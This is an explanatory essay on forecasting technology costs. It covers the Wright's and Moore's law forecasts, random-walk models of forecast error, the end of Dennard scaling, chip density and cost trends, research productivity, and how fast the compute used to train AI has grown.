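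Solar power may soon provide a test of Moore's law against Wright's law. Baumgärtner and Farmer (2026), in *Will national renewable costs continue declining?*, calculate that at current growth rates solar and wind would supply all useful energy by about 2036, so deployment has to slow before then. They expect solar electricity to cost about $8 per megawatt-hour in 2050 if Moore's law holds, and $12 to $15 under Wright's law with plausible deployment scenarios. They consider this gap small compared with the uncertainty in either forecast, and describe the choice of method as an open question.

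Forecasters of AI chips also have to choose between Wright's law and Moore's law. In Epoch AI's data, buyers spent about five times as much on these chips in 2025 as in 2023. If spending levels off, computing per dollar should grow more slowly under Wright's law but keep growing at the same rate under Moore's.

Wright's law appeals to governments because it suggests that they can make a technology cheaper by paying for more of it. The correlation between production and cost doesn't prove this, because lower prices raise demand, so falling costs may be a cause of higher production as much as a result of it. Lafond and colleagues also cite Magee and others, who found that costs kept falling exponentially in fields where experience, measured by yearly patents, was not growing exponentially.

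### How the error grows with the horizon

In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) worked out how wide a range a forecaster should put around an extrapolated trend. They treat the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift:

log cost(t) = log cost(t−1) + μ + n(t)

The drift μ is the average yearly change, which is negative when costs fall. The term n(t) is a random shock with mean zero and standard deviation K.

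The more common method, fitting a straight line on a logarithmic chart, assumes that costs return to the line after an unusual year. A random walk model doesn't assume this, so if a shortage makes chips 20% more expensive than expected this year, its forecast for every later year also rises by 20%.

A forecast τ years ahead has two sources of error. The shocks in those years add up to a variance of τK² if they are independent. The forecaster has also estimated the drift from only m yearly changes, so the estimate has a variance of K²/m, and projecting it τ years ahead multiplies this by τ². Together they give

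variance of the forecast error = K² × (τ + τ²/m)

Future shocks and uncertainty about the drift contribute equally to forecast error when the forecast horizon τ equals the length of the record m. At longer horizons, uncertainty about the drift contributes more. For example, if K is 0.3, one standard deviation of error in a ten-year forecast is a factor of about 3 with 30 years of data and about 5 with five years of data.

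The forecaster also has to estimate K from the same data. Allowing for this multiplies the expected squared error, measured in units of the estimated K, by (m − 1)/(m − 3). This factor is 2 when m is 5 and undefined when m is 3.

Shocks may also persist, with a good year tending to follow another good year. To allow for this, Farmer and Lafond let part of each shock carry over into the next year:

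n(t) = v(t) + θ × v(t−1)

where the v terms are independent and θ is the share carried over. With K unchanged, this multiplies the variance of a long-range forecast by about (1 + θ)² / (1 + θ²), or 1.9 when θ is 0.63.

Farmer and Lafond tested the model on 53 technologies whose costs had fallen significantly. They fitted it to six years of prices (five yearly changes) at a time and made 6,391 forecasts up to 20 years ahead. The errors grew with the horizon at about the rate the formula gives. After adjusting for horizon and volatility, they could also describe the errors for very different technologies with a single distribution.

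When Farmer and Lafond assumed independent shocks, the expected squared errors were too small by about a factor of two. A θ of 0.63 gave a good match, but they chose that value to fit the errors, so the match in overall size is not an independent test. The match across 20 horizons is better evidence, because adjusting θ alone could not have corrected a formula with the wrong shape. However, averaging separate estimates of θ for each technology gives only 0.25, a value their tests reject. They could not tell whether the discrepancy comes from short records or a fault in the model.

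Forecast errors fell as Farmer and Lafond increased the number of past yearly changes used for each forecast from 4 to 16. In forecasts more than 11 years ahead, costs tended to fall slightly less than predicted.

Enough time has passed to check their own forecast for solar modules. They started from a price of $0.82 per watt in 2013 and a decline of about 10% a year, which gives a median of about $0.30 for 2023, or roughly $0.33 in 2020 dollars. Baumgärtner and Farmer give a typical cost of $0.26 for that year. The forecast did well, since one standard deviation in the model is about a factor of two at a ten-year horizon. But a single result can't show whether the model's range was too wide or too narrow.

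### Has computing grown faster than exponentially?

The growth rate of information technology seems to have risen over more than a century. In *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2011) reanalysed the six series to which Koh and Magee had fitted constant growth rates. They used a more flexible curve, which includes constant growth as a special case, and found that doubling times had shortened in all six series. They could reject constant exponential growth in each.

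In the flexible curve, the doubling time shrinks by the same amount every year. If a two-year doubling time shrank by one month a year, it would reach zero after 24 years and performance would become infinite. This is physically impossible, so growth of this kind has to break down before that point.

Other curves fit about as well. One joins two exponentials at a break. In another, which Kurzweil proposed, the growth rate itself grows exponentially, but performance stays finite at every date. The curves lie close together over the years with data and diverge wildly afterwards, so a forecaster can't tell from the historical record which one to extend.

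A single break would match the one Nordhaus found in computing per dollar around 1944. If a single break explains the past acceleration, that acceleration is no reason to expect another. The data also come from a 2006 study, so they miss the later slowdown in disk density. Nagy and colleagues warn that curves fitted to the whole record may not predict the future, and they were already preparing the hindcasts they published in 2013.

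### A forecast range for AI chips

Epoch AI estimates growth in computing per dollar at 49% a year, with a 90% interval of 36% to 66%. That rate implies a 4.9-fold gain over four years (range 3.4 to 7.6) and a 54-fold gain over ten (range 22 to 159).

These ranges cover only uncertainty about the slope. To include yearly shocks, a forecaster needs a value for K. Farmer and Lafond found that technologies that improve faster also fluctuate more, with K roughly equal to 0.02 plus 0.76 times the continuous rate of improvement. Growth of 49% a year is a continuous rate of 0.40, which gives a K of about 0.32.

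Epoch AI's data suggest a similar value. Chips bought in 2024 offered 23% more performance per dollar than those bought in 2023, and chips bought in 2025 offered 91% more than those bought in 2024. The natural logarithms of these gains are 0.21 and 0.65, with a standard deviation of 0.31. Two yearly changes are far too few for a reliable estimate, but 0.3 seems a reasonable value to try.

Epoch AI's interval for the slope implies a standard error of about 0.061 in the continuous growth rate. With independent shocks, the variance after ten years is

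(0.061 × 10)² + 0.3² × 10 = 0.37 + 0.90 = 1.27

The standard deviation is therefore 1.13. A 90% interval extends 1.645 standard deviations either way, or a factor of 6.4 above and below the central forecast. The last column of the table assumes correlated shocks with a θ of 0.63.

| Horizon | Central forecast | Slope uncertainty only | With independent shocks | With correlated shocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
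| 4 years | 4.9-fold | 3.4 to 7.6 | 1.7 to 14 | 1.3 to 19 |
| 10 years | 54-fold | 22 to 159 | 8 to 340 | 5 to 550 |

The ranges in the last column may be too wide for computing. Farmer and Lafond's separate estimates of θ are 0.19 for transistors, 0.14 for memory chips and −0.15 for hard disks, although each comes from fewer than 40 years of prices. If performance per dollar tends to pause after a jump, while buyers wait for the next generation of chips, some of the shocks will cancel out.

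However, yearly shocks also make the slope less certain than Epoch AI's interval implies. If the shocks have a standard deviation of 0.3, three years of data give a standard error of 0.3/√3, or 0.17, for the growth rate, nearly three times the 0.061 used above. Using 0.17 with independent shocks widens the ten-year range to between about 2 and 1,400, which is too wide to be much use for planning.

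A longer record can narrow the range if older hardware is a good guide to AI chips. Epoch AI lists a historical series for CPUs (general-purpose processors) in which computing per dollar doubled every 2.32 years, a rate that would give about 20-fold growth in ten years. That is just below the range that allows only for uncertainty in the slope, but well inside the ranges that include shocks.

Electronic components often improve in jumps like the one Blackwell produced. M'Hamdi and Jeong (2026), in *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities*, analysed 1.74 million product records from two distributors' catalogues. For each of 29 capabilities, such as memory clock speed, they tracked the level reached by the top 1% of products and counted a rise of more than 26% as a substantial advance. About 78% of these advances lasted a single year. In three-year periods that began with an advance,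 the first year accounted for an average of 79% of the gain. Starting each period in a year chosen for its large gain raises this last figure.

M'Hamdi and Jeong tried to forecast advances in 204 capabilities using four measures of past progress. Adding 20 indicators, which covered the mix of products on sale and competition between manufacturers, didn't make the forecasts more accurate.

### Missing technologies and lasting changes of slope

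The hindcasts probably make technology look more predictable than it is. Their main source is a database compiled largely from published studies of experience curves, and researchers are more likely to study products that became cheaper. Farmer and Lafond also removed 13 of their 66 technologies because costs had not fallen significantly, including nuclear electricity, whose cost rose by about 14% a year in their data. They chose these using the full record, including the years the hindcasts were meant to predict, so a forecaster at the time could not have known which technologies to leave out.

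Much of the data on chemicals comes from a book published in 1972, so those hindcasts stop before the oil price shock of the following year. The 2013 comparison, Farmer and Lafond's tests and those of Lafond and colleagues are not independent confirmations of one another, because they use largely the same database and share an author, J. Doyne Farmer.

The random walk model allows costs to drift away from the old trend line but assumes that the average rate of change stays the same. Hard disks show how wrong a forecast can be when that rate changes. In Farmer and Lafond's data, disk prices fell at a continuous rate of 0.58 a year, with a K of 0.32. Extending this trend for 12 years gives a fall of about 1,000-fold, and the smallest fall in the model's 95% range is about 20-fold. Between 2012 and 2024, disk prices fell only about sixfold.

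Farmer and Lafond acknowledge that trends sometimes break, and some of the technologies they tested did change slope. The average errors include these cases, so the model can be right about technologies in general but badly wrong about one of them. Using a longer record reduces the error while the slope is constant, but after a lasting change it keeps the forecast close to the old rate for longer.

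A trend can also flatten while the progress behind it continues at the same rate. Wind turbines have become about 4% cheaper each year, but Baumgärtner and Farmer find no long-term fall in the other costs of building a wind farm, such as installation and permits. As turbines get cheaper, these other costs make up more of the total, so the total falls more slowly. Baumgärtner and Farmer expect the cost of wind electricity to level off at about $35 per megawatt-hour, even if turbines keep getting cheaper at the same rate.

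## Why computing trends last and why they break

The random walk model assumes that the average rate of improvement stays the same, so forecasters can't use it to predict a change in that rate. To do that, they have to know what produces the improvement, as does anyone applying the counterfactual test.

Moore's law has four common explanations: engineers could keep shrinking the same device, the industry turned a forecast into a target, sales of each generation of chips paid for the next, and companies kept spending more on research. All four can be partly true, but each implies a different way for the trend to end.

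### How shrinking a transistor made it faster

For decades the industry mostly improved one device, the MOS transistor. A voltage on its gate switches on a current in a channel in the silicon below, and a thin insulating layer separates the two. Engineers didn't need a new kind of switch for each generation as long as the old one still worked at a smaller size. Critchlow's *MOSFET Scaling* traces this shrinking from 1970 to 1998 and credits it with large improvements in speed and power use.

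A transistor stops working properly if engineers shorten only its channel, because the voltage at the far end starts to interfere with the gate and the transistor turns on too easily. Dennard, Gaensslen and colleagues (1974), in *Design of Ion-Implanted MOSFET's with Very Small Physical Dimensions*, avoided this by changing three things by the same factor, κ:

- They divided every dimension by κ, including the thickness of the insulator.
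- They divided the voltages by κ.
- They multiplied by κ the concentration of doping atoms, the impurities that control how silicon conducts.

An electric field is voltage divided by distance, so it doesn't change when both shrink by the same factor, κ, and the small transistor behaves like the large one. Dennard and colleagues tested this with κ = 5, using insulators 100 and 20 nanometres thick. When they rescaled the smaller transistor's voltages and currents by five, its measured curves closely matched those of the larger one.

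The effect on power follows from four quantities. The National Research Council's *Dennard Scaling and Implications* (2012) gives 1.4 as the typical value of κ per chip generation.

| Quantity | Changes by | With κ = 1.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Circuits per unit of area | κ² | 2.0 |
| Capacitance of each circuit (charge held per volt) | 1/κ | 0.71 |
| Voltage squared | 1/κ² | 0.51 |
| Switches per second | κ | 1.4 |
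| Power per unit of area (the product) | 1 | 1 |

A chip with twice as many circuits, each switching 1.4 times as often, makes about 2.7 times as many switches per second. The energy of each switch, which is proportional to capacitance times voltage squared, falls by the same factor. Customers therefore got twice as many transistors running 1.4 times as fast, for the same power and roughly the same price.

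### Why clock speed stalled

Real chips got hotter long before Dennard scaling ended. Horowitz, Alon and colleagues report in *Scaling, Power, and the Future of CMOS* that makers held the supply voltage at 5 volts from the early 1980s to the mid-1990s so that new chips would work with existing systems. They could do this because they had switched to CMOS, a circuit style that cut a processor's power about tenfold. They also doubled clock speed with each generation, faster than shrinking alone allowed, partly by splitting each calculation into shorter steps. Together, these choices raised power per unit of area about 30-fold.

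Horowitz (2014) finds that basic circuits became 100 times faster after the mid-1980s, while the performance of a single processor rose more than 3,000-fold. The extra gain came from design and from having more transistors to work with.

Leakage then stopped voltages from falling. A transistor that is switched off still leaks a little current, and this current grows exponentially as the threshold voltage (the voltage at which the transistor turns on) falls. The exponent depends on temperature, not on the transistor's size. Dennard and colleagues had pointed this out in 1974. Dividing the temperature by κ as well would have meant running their test device at about 60 kelvin, or −213 °C.

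Leakage was negligible when thresholds were around 2 volts, so for decades designers could lower them freely. Horowitz and colleagues' figures imply that by 2005 a reduction of 0.08 volts raised leakage tenfold. One more generation of scaling would divide a threshold of 0.4 volts by 1.4, lowering it to 0.29 volts and raising each transistor's leakage about 27-fold. Designers therefore stopped lowering the threshold. They could not keep lowering the supply voltage either, because a transistor slows down when its supply voltage is only just above its threshold.

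The insulator under the gate reached a limit at about the same time. According to Shape of Code's *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moores law* (2026), significant current leaked through it once it was less than seven atoms thick. In 2007 chipmakers replaced it with a hafnium-based material that does the same job in a thicker layer. Transistors could then keep shrinking, but supply voltages stayed close to one volt.

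If voltage stays fixed while everything else in the table scales as before, power per unit of area changes by

κ² × (1/κ) × κ × 1 = κ²

so it doubles with each generation. Even at a constant clock speed it still rises by a factor of κ, or 1.4. Makers had already used up the cooling they could easily provide, so they stopped raising clock speeds. Intel's fastest Pentium 4 ran at 3.8 GHz in 2004, and the fastest desktop processors of 2024 reached about 6 GHz in short bursts. Growth of 1.4-fold every two years would have given about 110 GHz.

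Transistor counts, meanwhile, stayed on trend. The Pentium 4 of 2000 had 42 million transistors and Nvidia's H100 of 2022 has 80 billion, a doubling every two years. Part of this growth came from larger chips. The H100 has nearly four times the area of the Pentium 4, so transistors per square millimetre doubled only about every two and a half years. The machines that print circuits can expose about 860 square millimetres at once, and the H100 already takes up 814, so chipmakers can't get another fourfold gain from larger dies. Nvidia instead joined two dies in its Blackwell chips.

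### Cores, specialised circuits and shorter numbers

After clock speeds stopped rising, chipmakers used the additional transistors to do more calculations at once. The National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011) describes this shift as the end of the single processor's dominance.

Two processor cores running at half speed can do the work of one at full speed, and the slower cores can run at a lower voltage. If the voltage can drop by 20%, each operation takes 36% less energy, because energy depends on voltage squared. But the program must have enough work that can run in parallel. When a share p of the work can be divided among n cores, the speed-up is

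1 / ((1 − p) + p/n)

With p = 0.95, a hundred cores make the program about 17 times faster, and no number of cores can make it more than 20 times faster. Neural networks suit parallel chips unusually well because most of their multiplications don't depend on one another. Programs that must run one step at a time have gained much less from the same chips.

Specialised circuits also save energy by doing more arithmetic per instruction. A general-purpose processor has to fetch and decode an instruction before it does any arithmetic. Suppose this overhead uses 20 units of energy and one multiplication uses 1 unit. An instruction that performs 100 multiplications spreads the overhead across all of them, cutting the total energy per multiplication from 21 units to 1.2. This is a 17.5-fold reduction, but removing the remaining overhead would reduce the energy by only another factor of 1.2.

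These changes explain most of "Huang's law", the rapid growth in the speed of Nvidia's GPUs on AI tasks. The law is named after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and *Heeding Huang's Law* (Merritt, 2023) credits the magazine IEEE Spectrum with the name. The law has no agreed doubling time. Nvidia's chief scientist, Bill Dally, reported a thousandfold gain in ten years for inference, which means running a trained model. The slides of his talk, *Hardware for Deep Learning* (NVIDIA, 2023), break down this gain.

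| Source of the gain | Approximate factor |
|---|---|
| Shorter numbers, from 32 bits to 8 | 16 |
| Instructions that do more arithmetic each | 12.5 |
| Finer manufacturing, from 28 to 5 nanometres | 2.5 |
| Sparsity (skipping multiplications by zero) | 2 |

Shortening the numbers helps so much because a multiplier combines every digit of one number with every digit of the other. A 32-bit multiplication takes 1,024 such combinations and an 8-bit one takes 64, a reduction by a factor of 16. Going from 8 bits to 4 could give another factor of four by the same rule, but the numbers can't get much shorter than that.

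Progress looks much slower when the number format is held constant. The K20X of 2012 performed about 4 trillion 32-bit operations a second, and the H100 performs about 67 trillion on its ordinary circuits. That is a factor of 17 in ten years, or a doubling every two and a half years. Power use also tripled, from 235 to 700 watts.

Nvidia's breakdown probably understates the contribution of manufacturing. Its chips went from about 7 billion transistors to 80 billion over the decade, and some of those transistors form the circuits for the more complex instructions. Without smaller transistors, Nvidia would have had less room for these circuits. Even so, a forecaster should not expect the next decade to repeat the factors of 16 and 12.5.

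### Forecasts that became targets

Once chipmakers expected rivals to double density on schedule, each had a reason to do the same. This expectation can't explain the early trend, because Moore doubted that anyone was planning a business around his 1975 forecast. It is a more plausible explanation for the 1980s, when competition between American and Japanese memory makers hurt any company that was late.

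American companies tried to get ahead by using some next-generation techniques in their 64-kilobit memory chips, and ran into delays. Japanese companies upgraded their existing 16-kilobit designs and reached the market almost two years earlier. They could then produce in volume and cut prices while their rivals were still starting up, and by 1983 they held about three-quarters of the world market. Before Japanese companies entered the market, such a delay would probably have pushed back the whole generation of chips. The episode also shows that a company could lose as much by moving faster than the expected pace as by falling behind it.

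Formal roadmaps followed in the 1990s, first for the American industry and then for the world. A new generation of chips needs new printing machines, chemicals, masks and design software, mostly from different suppliers. If one supplier is late, the others have invested too early. A roadmap reduces that risk by giving them a common date, so it could help bring about the progress it forecast.

However, agreeing on a target could not overcome a physical limit. The 2001 edition of the international roadmap projected clock speeds of almost 29 GHz in 2016. The industry missed that target by a wide margin, even though it had a shared plan and customers who wanted faster processors.

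The law also looked steady partly because people kept changing what it measured. Moore's 1975 graph has no chips from 1965 to 1968. He explained in 1979 that he had left them out because hardly any products of those years came close to the complexity possible at the time. Robert Noyce, who co-founded Intel with him, reprinted the graph in 1977 under a label that no longer limited it to complex chips, so readers saw nearly twenty years of unbroken growth in chips generally.

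By the early 1980s people were applying the law mainly to memory chips, whose regular layout made progress easy to compare. Later they also applied it to processor speed. An analysis of 43 memory chips from the late 1970s to the mid-1990s found that density doubled about every 26 months. The growth since then has been real, but a theory of Moore's law doesn't need to explain a single constant rate since 1959.

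Demand made the targets affordable. Memory makers introduced chips with four times the capacity every two or three years, and many customers upgraded each time, which helped pay for the next generation. When customers stop wanting more, as happened with camera pixels, this funding disappears even if engineers could keep improving the product.

### Rising research effort

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, found that doubling chip density took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. They define research productivity as

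research productivity = growth rate / effective number of researchers

"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" assumes that transistor density grows at a constant 35% a year, the continuous rate that doubles it every two years. If growth has slowed, research productivity has fallen further than the paper estimates.

Bloom, Jones and colleagues calculate the number of researchers from research spending instead of counting people. As they explain in the working-paper version (2017), they added up the research spending of 30 chip companies and 11 equipment makers from around the world, then divided the total by the average income of American men with at least a bachelor's degree. The result is the number of graduates the money could have hired, although some of it paid for equipment. Dividing by wages prevents a general rise in pay from looking like a rise in research effort.

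Many of the companies also did research unrelated to chips, so Bloom and colleagues used patents to estimate the relevant share. Semiconductor patents fell from 75% of Intel's total in 1970 to 8% in 2010. The researchers' result depends heavily on what they count as chip research.

| Research spending counted | Fall in productivity, 1971–2014 |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 18-fold |
| Each company's spending, weighted by its share of chip patents | 8-fold |
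| All spending by chip companies, part of that by conglomerates | 26-fold |
| Intel only | 347-fold |
| Intel and AMD | 352-fold |

The last two rows are poor measures of the industry. Intel accounted for only 0.4% of chip research spending in 1971, so its later growth partly reflects research that moved there from other companies. The lower figures could still be too high if records of early research are incomplete, which is why Bloom and colleagues included forgotten companies such as Fairchild Camera and Instrument. Even an eightfold fall would rule out the idea that a fixed number of researchers kept Moore's law going.

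Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, a commentary on an earlier draft, questions whether the result is surprising. After 25 doublings, chips were about 32 million times as dense as in the early 1970s. The next doubling added as much density as all the previous ones together, so it's not surprising that it took more people. This is a fair objection to calling ideas "harder to find", but it doesn't help anyone extrapolate the trend, because the next doubling still needs more effort than the last.

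Factories have become more expensive too. Rock's law, named after Arthur Rock, an early investor in Intel, is the observation that the cost of a leading chip factory doubles about every four years. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC opened one in 2020 that cost about $17 billion, when the world economy produced about $85 trillion a year. If Rock's law continued and the economy doubled every 25 years, a single factory would cost the world's entire annual output by about 2080. If factory costs instead grew by 13% a year, the slower rate McKinsey found for 2001–2014, this would happen around 2110. Rock's law must therefore fail eventually, and so must any version of Moore's law that depends on it.

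Money will become a constraint much earlier, because chip sales have to cover the cost of the factories. Newer factories have produced far more computing power, so chip prices have not risen as fast as factory costs. But as factories grow, the industry can support fewer of them, and a company can't save money by building only a small fraction of one. About two dozen companies made leading-edge chips in the early 2000s, compared with three in 2025: TSMC, Samsung and Intel.

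### Density, memory and cost in 2025 and 2026

Gains in density per generation have become smaller. By TSMC's figures, logic circuits became 1.8 times as dense between its 7-nanometre and 5-nanometre processes, and 1.6 times as dense between 5 and 3 nanometres. (The names no longer describe the size of any part.) The 2-nanometre process, which entered volume production in late 2025, fits about 15% more onto a typical chip than its predecessor. TSMC promises another 7 to 10% from the next version, A16, and about 20% from A14, due in 2028.

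One reason is that on-chip memory has almost stopped shrinking. A cell of static memory (SRAM), which keeps data next to the circuits that use it, takes up 0.021 square micrometres in both the 5-nanometre process and the main 3-nanometre one. A cell needs six closely matched transistors, and random differences between transistors grow as the transistors shrink. At 2 nanometres, memory density rose by a little over 10%.

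The effect on a whole chip depends on the mix of circuits. Suppose half the area is logic that becomes 1.6 times as dense, 30% is memory that does not shrink, and 20% is analogue circuits that become 1.1 times as dense. The new area is

0.5/1.6 + 0.3 + 0.2/1.1 = 0.79

of the old one, so overall density rises by only about 26%. As the logic shrinks, memory takes up more of the remaining area and holds back the next generation even more.

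Cost per transistor has improved less than density. The number of transistors a dollar could buy once doubled every 19 months, but according to an analysis that Milind Shah of Google presented in 2023, the cost of each transistor has been roughly flat since the 28-nanometre chips of the early 2010s. Press reports put the price of a 3-nanometre wafer at about $20,000 and a 2-nanometre one at about $30,000. If those prices are right, a 2-nanometre wafer costs 50% more but holds only about 15% more transistors, so each transistor costs 30% more. New processes usually get cheaper as they mature, and these prices include TSMC's profit, so the comparison may exaggerate the rise in production costs.

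Computing per dollar nevertheless grew by about 49% a year between 2023 and 2025. A forecaster who used cost per transistor would have missed this growth, because it came from better chip designs and from storing numbers in fewer bits, as well as from manufacturing. Computing per dollar is therefore the safer measure, but it can hide a shift from a gain that repeated every two years to one that will run out.

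Energy sets a more distant limit. EEPower's *Running out of power for data centers* gives the theoretical minimum for switching one bit as about 3 × 10^−21 joules, which is the Landauer limit, k_BT ln 2, at room temperature. It puts the practical minimum for a whole system at about 10^−17 joules per bit, over 3,000 times higher, because real circuits must also move data and distinguish signals from noise.

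Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2023 that chips built from present-day CMOS transistors could eventually perform about 4.7 × 10^15 four-bit operations per joule, roughly 200 times as many as the processors of the time. That gain is 7.6 doublings, so efficiency would reach the limit in the early 2040s if it doubled every 2.6 years, the rate Koomey found after 2000. The estimate combines several uncertain quantities, so the date could easily be wrong by years, and a different kind of device would have a different limit.

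### If research effort stops growing

Bloom and colleagues' result makes it possible to estimate how a levelling-off in research would affect density. In a simple model, progress gets harder as density rises:

growth rate = g × S × A^(−β)

Here A is density and S is research effort, both relative to their starting values. The initial growth rate of density is g, and β measures how quickly progress gets harder. For density to keep growing at the rate g, effort has to grow at the rate βg. An 18-fold increase in effort over 43 years is a continuous rate of 0.067 a year, and doubling density every two years is a rate of 0.347, so β is about 0.19.

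If effort stays constant instead, density after t years is

A = (1 + βgt)^(1/β)

If research were held constant from a point when transistor density was doubling every two years, density would grow 14-fold over the next ten years instead of 32-fold, and the doubling time would rise to 3.3 years. If the industry had kept research at its 1971 level, density would have grown about 1,100-fold by 2014, whereas doubling every two years over that period gives about 3 million-fold growth.

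In the model, doubling the number of researchers doubles the speed of progress. If researchers partly duplicate one another's work, so that doubling their number speeds up progress only 1.4-fold, constant effort would give a 20-fold gain in ten years. Either way, progress would slow without any new physical limit. On Bloom and colleagues' main estimate, Moore's law can continue at its old rate only if research effort keeps doubling about every ten years.

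## What the growth of AI compute is made of

Recent estimates put the growth of computing per dollar for AI chips at 30 to 50% a year. The compute behind the largest language models has grown about fivefold a year, so better chips can explain only part of it. A simple identity separates what developers spent from what each dollar bought:

training compute = money spent on the run × operations per dollar

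An equivalent form describes the equipment:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed per chip × share of peak speed achieved × duration

Suppose a developer trains a model for 100 days on 100,000 H100s. Each chip has a peak speed of about 10^15 FLOP/s, and the program reaches 40% of it. A hundred days is 8.64 × 10^6 seconds, so the run performs about 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP. At $26,000 each, the chips cost $2.6 billion, but the developer still owns them afterwards. If they lose value at a rate of 32% a year, the run uses up about $230 million of that value. The run's compute is the product of this $230 million and the number of operations each dollar bought, about 1.5 × 10^18.

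Both forms are true by definition. They help a forecaster only if someone can measure the factors separately, and developers of the leading models now publish little about those factors.

### Estimating compute and cost from partial information

If a developer describes a model's design and training data, outsiders can count the operations used to train it. In *AI and compute*, an analysis for OpenAI, Amodei and Hernandez (2018) started with the number of multiply-adds needed to process one training example. They multiplied it by 2, because each multiply-add is two operations, and by 3 to include adjusting the model afterwards, which takes about twice as much work as processing the example. They then multiplied by the number of examples and the number of passes through them.

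Training a language model takes about six floating-point operations (FLOP) per parameter (an adjustable number in the model) for each token (a word or part of a word) of training text. OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, has 175 billion parameters and was trained on about 300 billion tokens, so its training took about 3.2 × 10^23 FLOP.

If the design is secret but the hardware is known, the second form of the identity gives an estimate. AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition network, trained for five or six days on two GPUs with a peak speed of 1.58 × 10^12 FLOP/s each. Amodei and Hernandez assumed that it achieved 33% of that speed, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data. The result is 5 × 10^17 FLOP, about 7% more than they got by counting operations. But for a larger project, Neural Architecture Search, the estimate from chip time was 40% higher than the count.

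The compute estimates were meant to be accurate within a factor of two or three, which is good enough to measure a growth rate over several years. If compute grew fivefold a year for five years, a factor-of-two error in the last estimate would change the measured rate to 4.4-fold or 5.7-fold a year.

When a laboratory discloses neither the design of its models nor its hardware, researchers can estimate its computing power from its electricity capacity and spending. OpenAI has published the power capacity of the data centres it rents, which was 0.2 gigawatts (GW) at the end of 2023, 0.6 in 2024 and 1.9 in 2025. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) converts these figures into roughly 100,000, 400,000 and 1.7 million H100-equivalents, using the specifications of the chips OpenAI probably had. Press reports that OpenAI spent $16 billion on cloud computing in 2025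 lead to a similar estimate. That spending comes to roughly $1.80 an hour per H100-equivalent, assuming an average of about a million over the year. But a laboratory divides its computing power among research, training and serving customers, so researchers can't work out the size of any one run from the total.

Money spent on a run is also ambiguous, because developers keep the hardware. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, counted only the value that the hardware lost during training. They assumed that it loses value as fast as newer hardware improves, at 0.14 OOM a year:

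cost of the run ≈ value of one chip at the start × (chip-hours / 8,760) × 0.14 × ln 10

Here 8,760 is the number of hours in a year, and 0.14 × ln 10 is the 32% in the example above. With energy added, the estimated cost of training GPT-4 is $40 million, although buying the hardware would have cost about $800 million. Estimates based on cloud rental prices were about twice as high on average.

The growth rate depends much less on how cost is defined. Since 2016 the cost of the largest runs has grown 2.4-fold a year measured by the hardware's loss of value, and 2.5-fold measured by either rental prices or purchase price. All three measures cover only the final training run. Cottier and colleagues estimate that, counting experiments and failed attempts, developing a model takes between 1.2 and 4 times as much compute as the final run.

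### The measured trend from 2018 to 2026

Amodei and Hernandez found that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012. It grew 300,000-fold between AlexNet and AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Under Moore's law, with a doubling every two years, it would have grown 7-fold. AI Impacts quotes an earlier version of their analysis, which assumed a doubling every 18 months and gave 12-fold growth.

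"AI and Compute" attributed the growth mainly to researchers who found ways to use more chips at once and were willing to pay for them. Until 2014, most of the systems in its data were trained on one to eight GPUs, and at that scale a laboratory can multiply its chips tenfold for a modest sum. Even in 2018, according to the analysis, the largest runs probably used hardware that had cost only single-digit millions of dollars.

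Their trend was based on 15 systems and ended near one that used a record amount of compute. In 2021 Alex Lyzhov noted that GPT-3 had used only about 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero three years earlier, and argued that growth had stalled. Growth looks faster when measured up to an unusually large model and slower when measured from one.

*Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) covers 123 systems that were highly cited, historically important or the best of their time, and divides the history of training compute into three eras.

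| Period | Models | Doubling time | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1952–2010 | All | 21 months | 17–29 months |
| 2010–2022 | Ordinary scale | 5.7 months | 4.3–9.0 months |
| Late 2015–2022 | Large scale | 9.9 months | 7.7–17 months |

Before 2010, training compute grew about as fast as computing per dollar, which doubled about every 18 months from 1945 to 2006 according to Nordhaus's figures. Spending on a typical AI project can therefore hardly have grown. A 2019 addendum to Amodei and Hernandez's article reports a similar result, with training compute doubling about every two years from 1959 to 2012. It also reports that booms and busts in AI funding had little effect on the trend.

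The third era is less certain than the other two. It consists of models such as AlphaGo that companies trained with 10 to 100 times more compute than usual. Sevilla and colleagues picked out these models by eye, then chose a statistical threshold that gave the same selection. They say they are not confident in the distinction. Moving the threshold changes the large models' doubling time only slightly, to between 10 and 12 months.

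Epoch AI, where several of these researchers later worked, has kept extending the data. It now reports that training compute for the largest language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020 (with a 90% interval of fourfold to sixfold). That is a doubling every 5.2 months, or 0.7 orders of magnitude a year.

The most recent years contribute little to this estimate, because data on closed models are scarce after early 2025. The largest training run of known size, for xAI's 2025 model Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. That is roughly 1,700 times as much as GPT-3 used five years earlier, an increase of a little over fourfold a year. Laboratories may well have carried out larger runs since then that outsiders cannot estimate.

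### How the choice of models and dates changes the rate

In 2024 Epoch AI measured the trend in several ways on data up to May of that year.

| Models | From | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| All notable models | 2010 | 4.1-fold |
| Ten largest at the time of release | 2010 | 5.3-fold |
| Ten largest, without two AlphaGo programs | 2018 | 4.2-fold |
| Ten largest, with the AlphaGo programs | 2018 | 3.3-fold |
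| Notable language models | Mid-2017 | 9.5-fold |
| Ten largest language models | Mid-2020 | 5.0-fold |

Including AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero lowers the recent growth rate for the largest models from 4.2-fold to 3.3-fold. Epoch AI prefers to leave them out because, unlike most other models, they spent most of their compute simulating games to learn from. This is reasonable for forecasting language models, but it would be harder to defend if developers went back to spending most of their compute on simulated practice.

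Language models grew so quickly after 2017 because they started small. By about 2020 they had caught up with the largest AI systems of any kind, and after that, developers' budgets and hardware limited their growth. A forecaster who extended the 9.5-fold rate would have mistaken this catching up for a lasting trend.

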